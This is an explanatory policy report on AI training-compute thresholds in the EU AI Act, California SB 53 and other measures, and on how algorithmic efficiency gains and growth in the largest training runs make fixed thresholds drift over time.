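# Keeping AI regulatory thresholds current as algorithmic efficiency and inference compute grow

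## What a compute threshold is and which laws use one

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law or regulation, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on extra duties. It covers the arithmetic used to train the model, which means adjusting the model's internal values (its parameters) until they fit a large body of data. This arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as one multiplication. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. California's law on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 FLOP.

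Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, while chip makers advertise speed, in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse because a single legal measure can use both. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, for example, had one threshold for models, in total operations, and another for data centres, in operations per second. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and reaching 10^26 would take more than half a million.

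Lawmakers set most of these thresholds between 2023 and 2025, and AI developers have changed their methods considerably since then. Whether a threshold is still right depends on what its drafters wanted it to do.

### Why legislators chose training compute

A legislator who wants developers to take precautions before they release a powerful model needs a measure that is available before release. Training compute is one such measure, and it gives some indication of a model's ability because of regularities that researchers call scaling laws. As developers use more compute to train a language model, its loss (its error in predicting the next piece of text) falls along a fairly smooth curve, and models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces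 a plot of 231 language models in which the larger training runs reach lower loss. The study shares a title with Heim and Koessler's paper, and Lennart Heim worked on both, so the two are not independent sources.

Compute thresholds also have practical advantages. A company planning a large training run has to secure thousands of chips in advance, so it knows before training starts roughly how much compute it will use. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without learning anything about the model's design or data. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer can tune a model to score well on a particular benchmark, but cutting compute without changing the training methods generally produces a less capable model.

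Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run cost about $7 million, and those for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. They assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, which they call optimistic, and they leave out staff and any compute beyond the main training run. Even so, a threshold that high exempts most universities and small companies, which is part of its appeal.

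Outside checking is the least certain of these advantages. Erben and colleagues think comprehensive verification probably requires new legal frameworks or international agreements, and they find it unclear whether the AI Act gives the regulator any access to cloud providers' records. For now, regulators depend heavily on what developers report.

### A filter, not a measure of risk

Heim and Koessler made the first full, though modest, case for compute thresholds. Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but all three correlations are loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to emerge suddenly even though loss falls gradually. The harm a capable model can do also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can absorb an attack or a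 failure. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a very crude proxy for risk.

They therefore recommend that a crude measure that is easy to apply should trigger light duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. The safeguards a developer must adopt should then depend on the test results. They allow a few precautionary measures at the threshold itself, provided that developers can drop any that turn out to be unnecessary. Other fields of regulation work in a similar way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

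Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that regulating by compute threshold is short-sighted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her view that the relation between training compute and risk is neither stable nor steadily increasing. Heim and Koessler reply that she misdescribes what thresholds do in the laws that use them. Their reply is a good answer to the complaint that compute measures risk badly, since a threshold used as a filter need not measure risk. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about stability, because a filter fails when it no longer catches the models it was built for. Heim and Koessler themselves say that regulators should update thresholds and add other metrics as the technology changes.

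### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers can work out a model's training compute from its design or from the chips they used.

The first method starts from the parameters. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, a forward pass through the model produces a prediction and takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, takes about four. So, for most large language models:

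training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters that a token passes through count as active.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, so its training took about 2.43 × 10^12 operations per token. Over roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, that comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The simple formula leaves out work that grows with the length of the training texts, but the gap is only about 6% because some 95% of the training used texts of moderate length, around 8,000 tokens. By either count, the model is at about four times the EU's threshold and well below California's.

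The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. In language model training it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend time waiting for data or for one another. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, it would be about 4 × 10^23. Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation, which a developer can determine from its logs.

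The formula can also be used to estimate training time from total compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size needs about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. It would pass 10^25 on the eighteenth day.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works with any training technique, and keeps the model's design and data confidential. However, it doesn't show which technique used which operations, which makes it awkward to use with a law that counts only some kinds of computation. The parameter method can separate them, but it requires developers to disclose more. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both figures and look closer if they differ greatly. In earlier work they cite, the two methods differed by a factor of two at most, even where researchers had to guess some of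 the inputs.

The Commission accepts either method, or any other, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate within 30%. That margin matters only for models near the 10^25 threshold. For example, a reported 8 × 10^24 operations is compatible with a true figure of 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips perform roughly twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so anyone using the hardware formula has to use the peak speed for the number format in which the training ran.

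### The thresholds in law

The table lists two compute figures for the EU. The lower one, 10^23, helps determine whether a model counts as a general-purpose AI model, and the higher one marks the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the category with the heaviest duties. The table also includes measures that are no longer in force, because they shaped the later ones. Entries marked "unconfirmed" need checking against the official text before anyone relies on them.

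| Measure | Threshold | Date | Main duties triggered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force August 2024; duties apply from 2 August 2025 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity | In force; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines under the AI Act | More than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | 18 July 2025 | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | In use as an indicative, non-binding criterion |
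| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | October 2023 | Notify the federal government, share results of adversarial testing, report on security of the model's parameters | Revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion rule | 10^26 operations (unconfirmed) | January 2025 | Export licence for the parameters of certain unpublished models (unconfirmed) | Withdrawal announced May 2025 (unconfirmed) |
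| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect from January 2026 | Transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection; a published safety framework from large developers | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations (unconfirmed) | Signed December 2025 (unconfirmed) | Safety protocols and incident reports (unconfirmed) | Due to take effect January 2027 (unconfirmed) |
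| South Korea, AI Basic Act decree | 10^26 FLOP (unconfirmed) | January 2026 (unconfirmed) | Risk assessment and mitigation, monitoring of safety incidents (unconfirmed) | In force (unconfirmed) |

The EU's compute threshold creates a legal presumption, while California's is part of a definition. In the EU, the legal test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations "shall be presumed" to have them. A provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. This is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler describe. California's law excludes models below its threshold, however capable they are. According to Orrick's *California's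 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law defines a frontier model as one designed for general use, trained on broad data and trained with more than 10^26 operations.

California adds a revenue test to its compute threshold. Its fuller duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which a summary by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm ZwillGen lists these duties as publishing a safety framework and updating it annually, reporting to the state on catastrophic risk, and protecting whistleblowers. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier,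 may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

The EU's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is looser and has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, while an unusually versatile one trained with less than 10^23 may be. The Commission derived the figure from the compute used to train existing models of around one billion parameters, because a recital of the Act treats models of at least that size, trained on a large amount of data, as general. The eight models it examined ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had proposed a different value in its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that some of its reference models, which academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

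Of these measures, the AI Act now has the strongest enforcement. Its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. The explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes, none of them to the compute threshold, and Ansari, writing in September, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

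In the United States, with the executive order gone, state law sets the general thresholds for frontier developers, and Congress could override it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft that followed in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

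### Why a fixed number ages

Four developments affect every figure in the table. The first is the falling cost of computation. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so a threshold that once covered only the richest companies gradually covers smaller ones too. The second is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and which can keep a capable model below the threshold. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, imagines a company that trains a large "teacher" above 10^25 FLOP, never markets it in the EU, and sells a nearly equal "student" whose own training stayed below that figure. The third is growth in inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer. A model that reasons at length or makes many attempts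 can perform better than its training compute would suggest. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. Finally, training methods improve. Each year developers need less training compute to reach a given level of ability, so the models just under a fixed threshold become more capable.

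## Measuring how fast better algorithms erode a fixed threshold

How quickly better training methods erode a fixed threshold depends on the factor by which the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. If that factor is g, an ability that once took C operations to produce takes C / g^t operations t years later. The requirement halves about every seven and a half months if g is 3, and about every three and a half months if g is 10. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although it includes anything that makes training more productive, including better data. It excludes cheaper chips because it is measured in operations, not dollars.

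The factor is hard to measure. Developers often keep the compute behind their models secret, and most benchmarks (standard tests of ability) soon stop being useful because models score close to full marks. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the published estimates at between 3 and 60 times a year, and some experiments have produced lower figures.

### Fitting a trend to many models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's number of parameters (N), number of training tokens (D) and loss on standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law that splits the loss into three parts:

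L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The other two terms shrink as developers add parameters and tokens. Ho and colleagues then let those two terms fall with the year of publication, Y, as well, at rates a and b measured from a reference year Y₀:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

A later model therefore behaves as though it had more parameters and data than it does. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at a rate of a/α + b/β, the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Most versions of the fitted equation omit E because the data were insufficient to estimate it precisely.

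In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which later authors round to 3, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, based on a 2024 study.

This method has trouble separating the effect of better techniques from that of larger budgets, because developers adopted both in the same years. It also assumes that all developers had equally good techniques at any given date. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho (2026) calls this assumption, which his own earlier work made, "clearly false". He reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. He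 also gives a wider interval for the 2024 estimate, 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data.

In a more recent study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated the separate effects of compute, release period and developer on scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Matching a given score took 7.5 times less compute in the last period of their data, which began in July 2024, than in the first, which ended in September 2023. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3.5 a year, not far from the older figure.

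They also found that efficiency varied widely around the trend. Within a single company, and after allowing for release dates, models near the top of the range turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as models near the bottom. That gap is larger than the 27-fold gain from three years of progress at 3 times a year. Even a perfectly updated threshold will therefore sort individual models quite roughly.

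### Taking improvements out one at a time

Experiments can separate the effect of better techniques from that of bigger budgets, because the researcher controls both. In an ablation, researchers remove one improvement from a modern training recipe and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports ablations on a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Most of the changes tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move to the transformer from an older type of network called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

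Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers could not test brought the total efficiency gain to about 76-fold. Directly extrapolating Ho and colleagues' trend over roughly the same years gives 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues trace much of that gap to scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. When they extended the two curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical large budget in 2023, the advantage of early transformers reached 352-fold. The discovery that developers had been training models on too little data for their size adds a factor of 3.7. With smaller improvements included, the total gain between 2012 and 2023 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two large changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the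 gain over the decade may have been only about 20-fold.

This matters for a threshold because both of those changes are now old. If developers trained ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers with no new ideas, their efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as scale increases. Their efficiency would remain about twice that of an ordinary transformer. A regulator with a threshold from 2023 should therefore measure progress against 2023 models.

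The experiments also have limits. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs. The experiments cover techniques only through 2023, do not test the effect of data, and leave out post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant or reasoning model.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, picked one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both together raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the whole period, which is less than the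 44-fold gain that multiplying the two separate gains would suggest.

That is the lowest of the main estimates, and Patel and Han explain that it may be too low for large models because some of the recipe changes help only at larger scale. The gains from better data may shrink at that scale, though, because mediocre text uses up scarce capacity in a small model but does little harm to a large one.

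### Comparing benchmark scores across years

The highest estimates come from finished commercial and open models, including their post-training. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, he lists the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Overall, he expects a 20-fold reduction per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

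The individual slopes range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000 a year, and the length of the record seems to matter a good deal. The steepest slope comes from less than seven months of data. The three scores that Scher could follow for more than two years gave factors of 9, 11 and 16 a year. All three series begin with OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. GPT-4 comfortably exceeded two of the scores, which probably makes those series start too high and fall too fast. It only just cleared the third, which gave the factor of 9. That is probably the study's most informative number for a threshold written in 2023, and it is well below the headline rate.

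Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, take a more indirect route. They first combine many benchmarks into a single capability scale, so that they can compare models that never took the same test. On that scale, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models and assumes that models within a generation use the same methods. The yearly rise in b is estimated from the leading models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, better methods have the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This figure depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only twelve models. Taken separately,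 the three generations give yearly factors of 5, 4 and 20, with uncertainty ranging from 1 to 50.

After reviewing all of this literature except the newest work, Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He presents this estimate tentatively and says it might change from one day to the next. As one check, he compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. They took about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model scores far higher on a broad knowledge test, which implies that efficiency grew 2- to 5-fold a year.

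### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Matching an old level of performance with less compute is easier than improving on the best performance, and Scher says he measures only the former, which he calls catch-up. A company that follows knows the goal is attainable, may know how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one score, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth or so of the compute, a difference that did not come from a tenfold improvement in algorithms during that week.

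Mertens and colleagues find that, among major developers, the least compute used to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold between January 2023 and March 2025, when their data end. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. At the frontier, however, they attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. The rate at which the compute needed for a fixed score falls is the right one to use for a threshold meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability. If the threshold is meant to cover only the leading models at the time, that rate matters less and the growth of the largest training runs matters more.

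The *Rosetta Stone* calculation also assumes, without data to test this, that the yearly efficiency gain is the same at 10^21 as at 10^25 FLOP. The experiments suggest that the gain changes with scale, but it is unclear in which direction, since the transformer's advantage grows with scale while the advantage of well-filtered data may shrink. Ho and colleagues never observed a 22,000-fold saving in their data and saw no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones by using every modern technique.

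Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on what the benchmarks test. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 scores much better on the benchmarks, while Llama 2 is probably better on obscure old forum posts. That loss matters little, but a regulator worried about help with biological weapons can't assume that the compute needed for this ability fell as fast as the compute needed for multiple-choice mathematics.

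Distillation also raises the catch-up estimates, because they normally count the compute used to train the small model but not to train the large model it learned from. Scher includes distilled models, while the *Rosetta Stone* study tries to exclude them, but developers often do not say which models are distilled. Scher also scores reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from using more compute at inference.

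At least one bias has the opposite effect. According to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), developers since GPT-4 have trained smaller models on more text than would minimise training compute, because small models are cheaper to run. They therefore use more training compute than they need for the same performance, so comparing these models with older ones understates how far the requirement has fallen.

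Agreement between estimates can mislead, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures of 3 to 4 times a year and argues that two describe the efficiency of training and one describes the efficiency of running a finished model. In one of the newest estimates, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pools four studies into a rate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He is studying how much AI research a fixed stock of chips can carry out, so his main input is the compute needed to run models. His figure is therefore weak evidence that a training threshold erodes slowly.

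### What became of 10^25

The table starts from the ability that required 10^25 FLOP of training in December 2023, when EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act. It shows how much compute the same ability would need three years later, and when the requirement would drop below 10^23 FLOP, the EU's lower figure for general-purpose models. Each row divides 10^25 by the yearly factor once for every year.

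| Yearly factor | Where the factor comes from | FLOP needed in December 2026 | Drops below 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, small experiments | 2.6 × 10^24 | early 2034 |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, experiments and extrapolation | 1.1 × 10^24 | early 2030 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3.7 × 10^23 | early 2028 |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 × 10^22 | mid-2026 |
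| 10 | Anson Ho, best guess | 10^22 | December 2025 |
| 16 | Scher, median | 2.4 × 10^21 | August 2025 |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 4.6 × 10^19 | early 2025 |

The last row can't be right. If it were, anyone could rent a single H100 chip for a weekend and train a model as capable as those that took 10^25 operations in 2023, because the chip performs 4.6 × 10^19 operations in about 33 hours at 40% utilisation. Patel and Han's largest runs used about a fifth of that computation, with good public data from 2025, and produced small research models, which they tested on easy questions. A rate of 60 times a year may describe how certain scores changed over certain months, but it cannot continue for three years, because a model small enough to train with 4.6 × 10^19 operations has too little capacity. Scher himself forecasts only one year ahead.

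The rows with rates from 3 to 10 times a year look the most credible for this purpose. The experiments behind the two lowest rows leave out post-training, which has driven much of the recent improvement, and the two highest rows rely on short records. Scher's rate for the score that GPT-4 just cleared, 9 times a year, would put the requirement at about 1.6 × 10^22 operations. The results for 3 and 10 times a year still differ nearly 40-fold. This matters because at 3 times a year, a model with the abilities of December 2023 still needs more than 10^23 operations and remains a general-purpose model by the Commission's main criterion, while at 10 times a year its requirement fell below that figure a year ago.

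By the same arithmetic, if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer who stays just under 10^25 FLOP today can reach capabilities that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2023, well above California's threshold. This estimate is less certain because it assumes that the savings seen in catching up to existing capabilities also apply to capabilities that nobody had reached in 2023.

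### What a regulator would have to measure

Most of the published range comes from poor data, not deep disagreement, so a regulator with the power to ask for information could narrow it considerably. It would first choose a few named models trained with about 10^25 FLOP in 2023 as a reference point, and a set of tests for the abilities the law is meant to address. The tests would have to stay private, so that developers could not train for them, and stay the same from year to year. Each year, the regulator would look for the models that match the reference models with the least training compute, running both at the same inference budget. It should look at several models at each level, since a single unusual model or wrong compute figure can determine the trend. An early version of Scher's analysis estimated efficiency gains of about 200 times a year because a public database listed the wrong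 compute for a couple of models.

Developers can supply the compute figures from their own logs. Ideally, they would report pre-training and post-training compute separately, along with the compute used to generate synthetic data and whether the model learned from a larger one. The regulator could then calculate the rate of algorithmic progress with and without distillation, which outsiders can only guess at. Getting these figures would be difficult if progress is fast, because the models that matter most for the measurement would fall below 10^23 FLOP, where developers often have no duty to document anything for the Commission.

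Experiments could settle the question of scale. Anson Ho asks for ablations at larger compute budgets and estimates of progress in post-training, and Patel and Han suggest repeating their own experiment with larger models. A public body could afford such experiments. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000, so one run for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and data from 2019 to 2025 would cost about $340,000, excluding staff, tuning and repeat runs.

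An easier test is already available. In December 2025, Scher took a DeepSeek model trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model trained with roughly 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, would match its index score of about 65. One commenter expected about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction. That date has passed, so anyone with sound compute figures for this year's small models and scores from the same version of the index can check which prediction was closer.

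## Deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold

If a law is meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, its threshold should fall as better algorithms let developers reach that ability with less compute. But a legislator may want to watch only the most advanced models of the day, because nobody has yet examined what they can do. A threshold with that purpose has to rise, because the largest training runs have grown year after year.

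Erben and colleagues leave the regulator to decide whether the threshold should show "what is coming down the pipeline" or capture all models at a particular level of capability. The AI Act's wording favours tracking the most advanced models, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with them. The Act's purpose supports this approach less clearly, because the heavier duties exist to address systemic risk, and a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2024 can still do so after a better model appears.

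### Three years of drift in both directions

Suppose that 10^25 FLOP marked the frontier in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the AI Act, and that the largest training runs have since grown four- to five-fold a year. After three years, a threshold that kept pace would be between

10^25 × 4³ = 6.4 × 10^26 and 10^25 × 5³ = 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP.

A threshold tied to the abilities models had in December 2023 would have fallen instead. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3- to 10-fold a year, it would now be between 10^22 and 3.7 × 10^23. The two thresholds started at the same number but would now differ by a factor of at least 1,700, and perhaps 125,000. That factor grows 12- to 50-fold every year, so no compromise between them can serve both purposes for long.

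The 10^25 FLOP threshold was below the frontier in December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released that month, took 5 × 10^25. The threshold was therefore a fifth of the largest known run. A threshold of 6.4 × 10^26 or more would keep that ratio only if the largest run today used at least 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and no publicly known run comes close.

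### How fast the largest training runs have grown

The four- to five-fold figure comes from a May 2024 analysis by Epoch AI. Training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year since about 2018 (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9) among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they were released. For the ten largest language models, it had grown about 5-fold a year since mid-2020 (3.1 to 7.3). As a check, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 operations in May 2020, to December 2023. Growth of 4-fold a year gives 4 × 10^25 operations, and 5-fold gives 8 × 10^25. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, fell between the two.

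The trend held until the middle of 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, ten times as many as Gemini 1.0 Ultra 19 months earlier, which is growth of 4.3-fold a year. No larger run seems to have become public since. Epoch AI's overview of its main findings, published alongside survey data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. If it still is, the largest run has grown only about 2.2-fold a year since December 2023, and a threshold set at a fifth of it would be 10^26. Extrapolating the older trend would put the threshold at 6.4 × 10^26 or higher, above any run whose size outsiders have estimated. A regulator who relied on extrapolation alone might therefore set a threshold that no known model exceeds.

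Part of the reason is that developers found better uses for their chips than a bigger training run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released a few months earlier. According to Epoch AI, post-training gave OpenAI better returns at the time, but the company could not yet scale it up to match the compute of GPT-4.5's whole run. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that the big companies were using a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training recipe before committing to a long run. It also reports that Grok 4, pre-trained on more data than any other model, was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

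Developers may well have done larger training runs without announcing them, because the hardware exists. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025) projected that the largest site would probably more than double its capacity by the end of 2026. At the 2025 rate, a single site could perform 10^27 operations in under two and a half months, and 10^25 in about 17 hours. Spending on compute is also growing. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth at 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI. Only the developers know how much of this spending went into any one model.

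Growth in training compute may slow after 2027, because Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around then. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the increase since 2018. If developers did not make up for the loss with more chips, growth would drop from between 4- and 5-fold a year to between 2.5- and 2.9-fold.

### Counting the models above the threshold

People usually quote Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. That count was still on the group's website in May 2026, but it only covers models up to the middle of 2025. The list includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, but not Grok 4, released that July.

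The count is also uncertain. Epoch AI rates its compute estimate as highly precise for only nine of the 33 models. It calls ten others speculative, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it lists a further 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but cannot rule out. Where a developer gave too few details, Epoch AI often inferred a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold, while another of Epoch AI's tables puts it at 2.1 × 10^26, about twice the threshold.

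Two groups have forecast how the number of models above a threshold will grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, project that the total computation available for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40% of it goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023.

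In those years, each tenfold band of training compute received roughly ten times as much compute in total as the band below it. Each model in the higher band also used ten times as much, so the two bands contained about the same number of models. This explains most of the forecast. As the frontier rises, there are more bands between it and a fixed threshold, so more models exceed the threshold, while the number of new models in the top band hardly changes.

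Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. It projects the size of that run from investment, chip prices and training time, then distributes the other models below it according to the historical pattern. In the table, the brackets show 90% intervals after Kumar and Manning's medians, and conservative and aggressive scenarios after Epoch AI's figures.

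| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | about 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | about 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | 235 (61–528) |

The two forecasts agree fairly well, but their agreement is weak support for either because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. Both probably undercount models when a threshold is far below the frontier, because fewer models there are notable enough to enter the database. Neither counts every fine-tuned version as a new model, but some of the models they count will never reach the EU market. Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their intervals. However, they had fitted the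 method to data from the same years, so the test shows that it describes the past well but doesn't show that it can predict.

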